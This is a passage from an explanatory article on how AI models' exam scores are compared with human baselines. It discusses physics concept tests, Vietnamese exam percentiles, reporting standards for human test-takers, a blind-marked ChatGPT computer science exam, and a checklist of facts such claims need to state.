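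Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but, according to Tech Brew (2024), also objected that the original study had not used trained graders for the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject his conclusion. Some of his percentiles are estimates based on statistical assumptions and could be off by a few points. His main argument does not depend on the exact figures, because a group with many repeat test-takers is a weak comparison group for a claim about future lawyers in general.

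In physics, too, a model's standing depends on which students it is compared with. GPT-4o scored 44% in English on the Mechanics Baseline Test, which covers forces, motion and energy. Kortemeyer and colleagues list four published student averages for this test: 35%, 48%, 66% and 73%. GPT-4o's score is above the first of these and below the other three. For their comparison, Kortemeyer and colleagues used the mean of the four averages, which doesn't match the average of any of the groups.

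The Vietnamese counts show how selection alone changes a percentile. Suppose a university physics course had admitted everyone who scored at least 7.0 in 2022, about half of all candidates. Among the admitted students, a mark of 8.0 would drop from the 77th percentile to the 55th, and a mark of 7.5 from the 64th to the 28th. Olympiad medal cut-offs are an extreme case of such selection.

A model's place in the distribution also depends on the exam year. The average Vietnamese candidate scored 5.57 in 2019 and 6.72 in 2022, so a score of 6.0 was above average in 2019 but well below average in 2022. Easier papers, stronger candidates or both could explain the change.

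### Standards for human baselines

When there is no official exam, researchers recruit their own test-takers, and the reader depends on them to describe who those people were. A reporting standard from 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), lists what such a description should contain. It covers tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, but its requirements apply equally well to physics:

- the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them;
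- their results, with any differences between their test and the models' test;
- the conditions, including what resources they could use.

The standard requires researchers to justify a human result that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score. *PhysElite* would have had to justify counting only the best student score on each problem, and Feng and colleagues' expert baseline would have failed the first requirement. Researchers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement.

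Companies did not fully meet the standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

Academic benchmarks are also often vague about their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 tests that combine pictures and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a number for it, but only one stated how much time people were allowed. This omission matters a great deal in physics, because Feng and colleagues' experts had as long as they needed, while a Vietnamese candidate had 75 seconds per question.

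### The dispute over tests made for people

Student exams have advantages as a yardstick for models. The questions and marking rules exist before anyone thinks of testing a model, so nobody has selected the questions because models fail them. Teachers also know what the marks mean. Kortemeyer and colleagues argue that, for education research, comparing models with students is more meaningful than using AI developers' benchmarks, and that concept tests are more standardised than individual course exams.

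A model's exam can also be marked under the same conditions as the students' exams. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) copied ChatGPT's answers onto an exam paper by hand and placed it among those of about 200 students. The ten teaching assistants who marked the exams did not know about this. ChatGPT scored 20.5 out of 40 and narrowly passed, while the students averaged 23.9. GPT-4 later scored 24, but its marker knew the answers came from a model.

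The same experiment also supports the critics. ChatGPT struggled with exercises on how standard algorithms work, which were among the easiest for students. It did very well on an exercise that students found hard, which used dynamic programming, a method of solving a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that ChatGPT's passing does not show the understanding one would expect of a person who passed, partly because many similar exercises and solutions are online.

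Critics argue that test results are useful because of what they predict. A student who can explain why a thrown ball has no upward force on it can probably also solve a problem about a sliding box, and decades of research on students support such inferences. Zeinfeld and colleagues write that it is far less clear what can be inferred from a chatbot's exam result. A model may not choose the wrong answers that students choose because of everyday experience, but it may fail on a question with a simple picture. In that case, the exam partly measures different skills in students and models.

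Kortemeyer and colleagues note that teachers use concept tests mainly to compare classes before and after instruction, not to judge individual students, and that students' scores do not always match their success in courses that require calculation.

These objections are more serious for some claims than for others. A teacher can judge whether students could use a chatbot to pass next week's multiple-choice quiz from its results on similar quizzes, even if its mistakes don't resemble a student's. But someone who concludes from the same results that the chatbot has "the physics ability of an average student" is predicting its performance on other tasks, and the evidence from chemistry questions, concept tests and Nguyen and colleagues' exam papers is against that prediction.

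One remedy is to report several scores instead of one. *Do great minds think alike?* also uses a version of item response theory that gives a separate skill value for each of several aspects of a question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes that a single ability value and a single difficulty value are often not enough to explain the results. Even separate marks for recall, application and diagrams on a physics exam would provide much of the information missing from a total score.

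Very high marks weaken the objection that a total score can hide an uneven profile, but they also make the percentile less useful. A model that answers 39 of 40 questions correctly cannot be failing all the application questions, or all the questions on any topic that appears more than once. But in 2022 a mark of 9.75 was already higher than the marks of 99.7% of candidates, so a stronger model's percentile could be at most 0.3 points higher. Distinguishing between stronger models requires harder problems, which usually have no student scores.

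### What a comparison has to report

A reader can judge a claim that a model beats students only if the claim comes with these facts:

- **Population:** who the people were, how many took part, in which year, and whether the percentile counts equal marks.
- **Questions:** whether the model and the people answered the same ones, in which language, which ones the researchers left out, and how those affect the total.
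- **Marking:** who did it, under which rules, and whether they knew which answers came from a model.
- **Model:** the exact version, its reasoning setting, and any tools, including web search.
- **Attempts:** how many there were, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
- **Dates:** when the questions and solutions became public, and when the developer released the model.

Such a claim about ChatGPT and the 2022 exam might begin: "ChatGPT's 13 February 2023 version scored 6.50 out of 10 on the education ministry's public sample paper, which was in Vietnamese and marked by answer key. Of the 325,525 candidates who sat the official 2022 exam, 37% scored lower." It would still need to give the number of attempts and explain how questions with pictures were handled. Marks for each level of question would show how much of the 6.50 came from recall.
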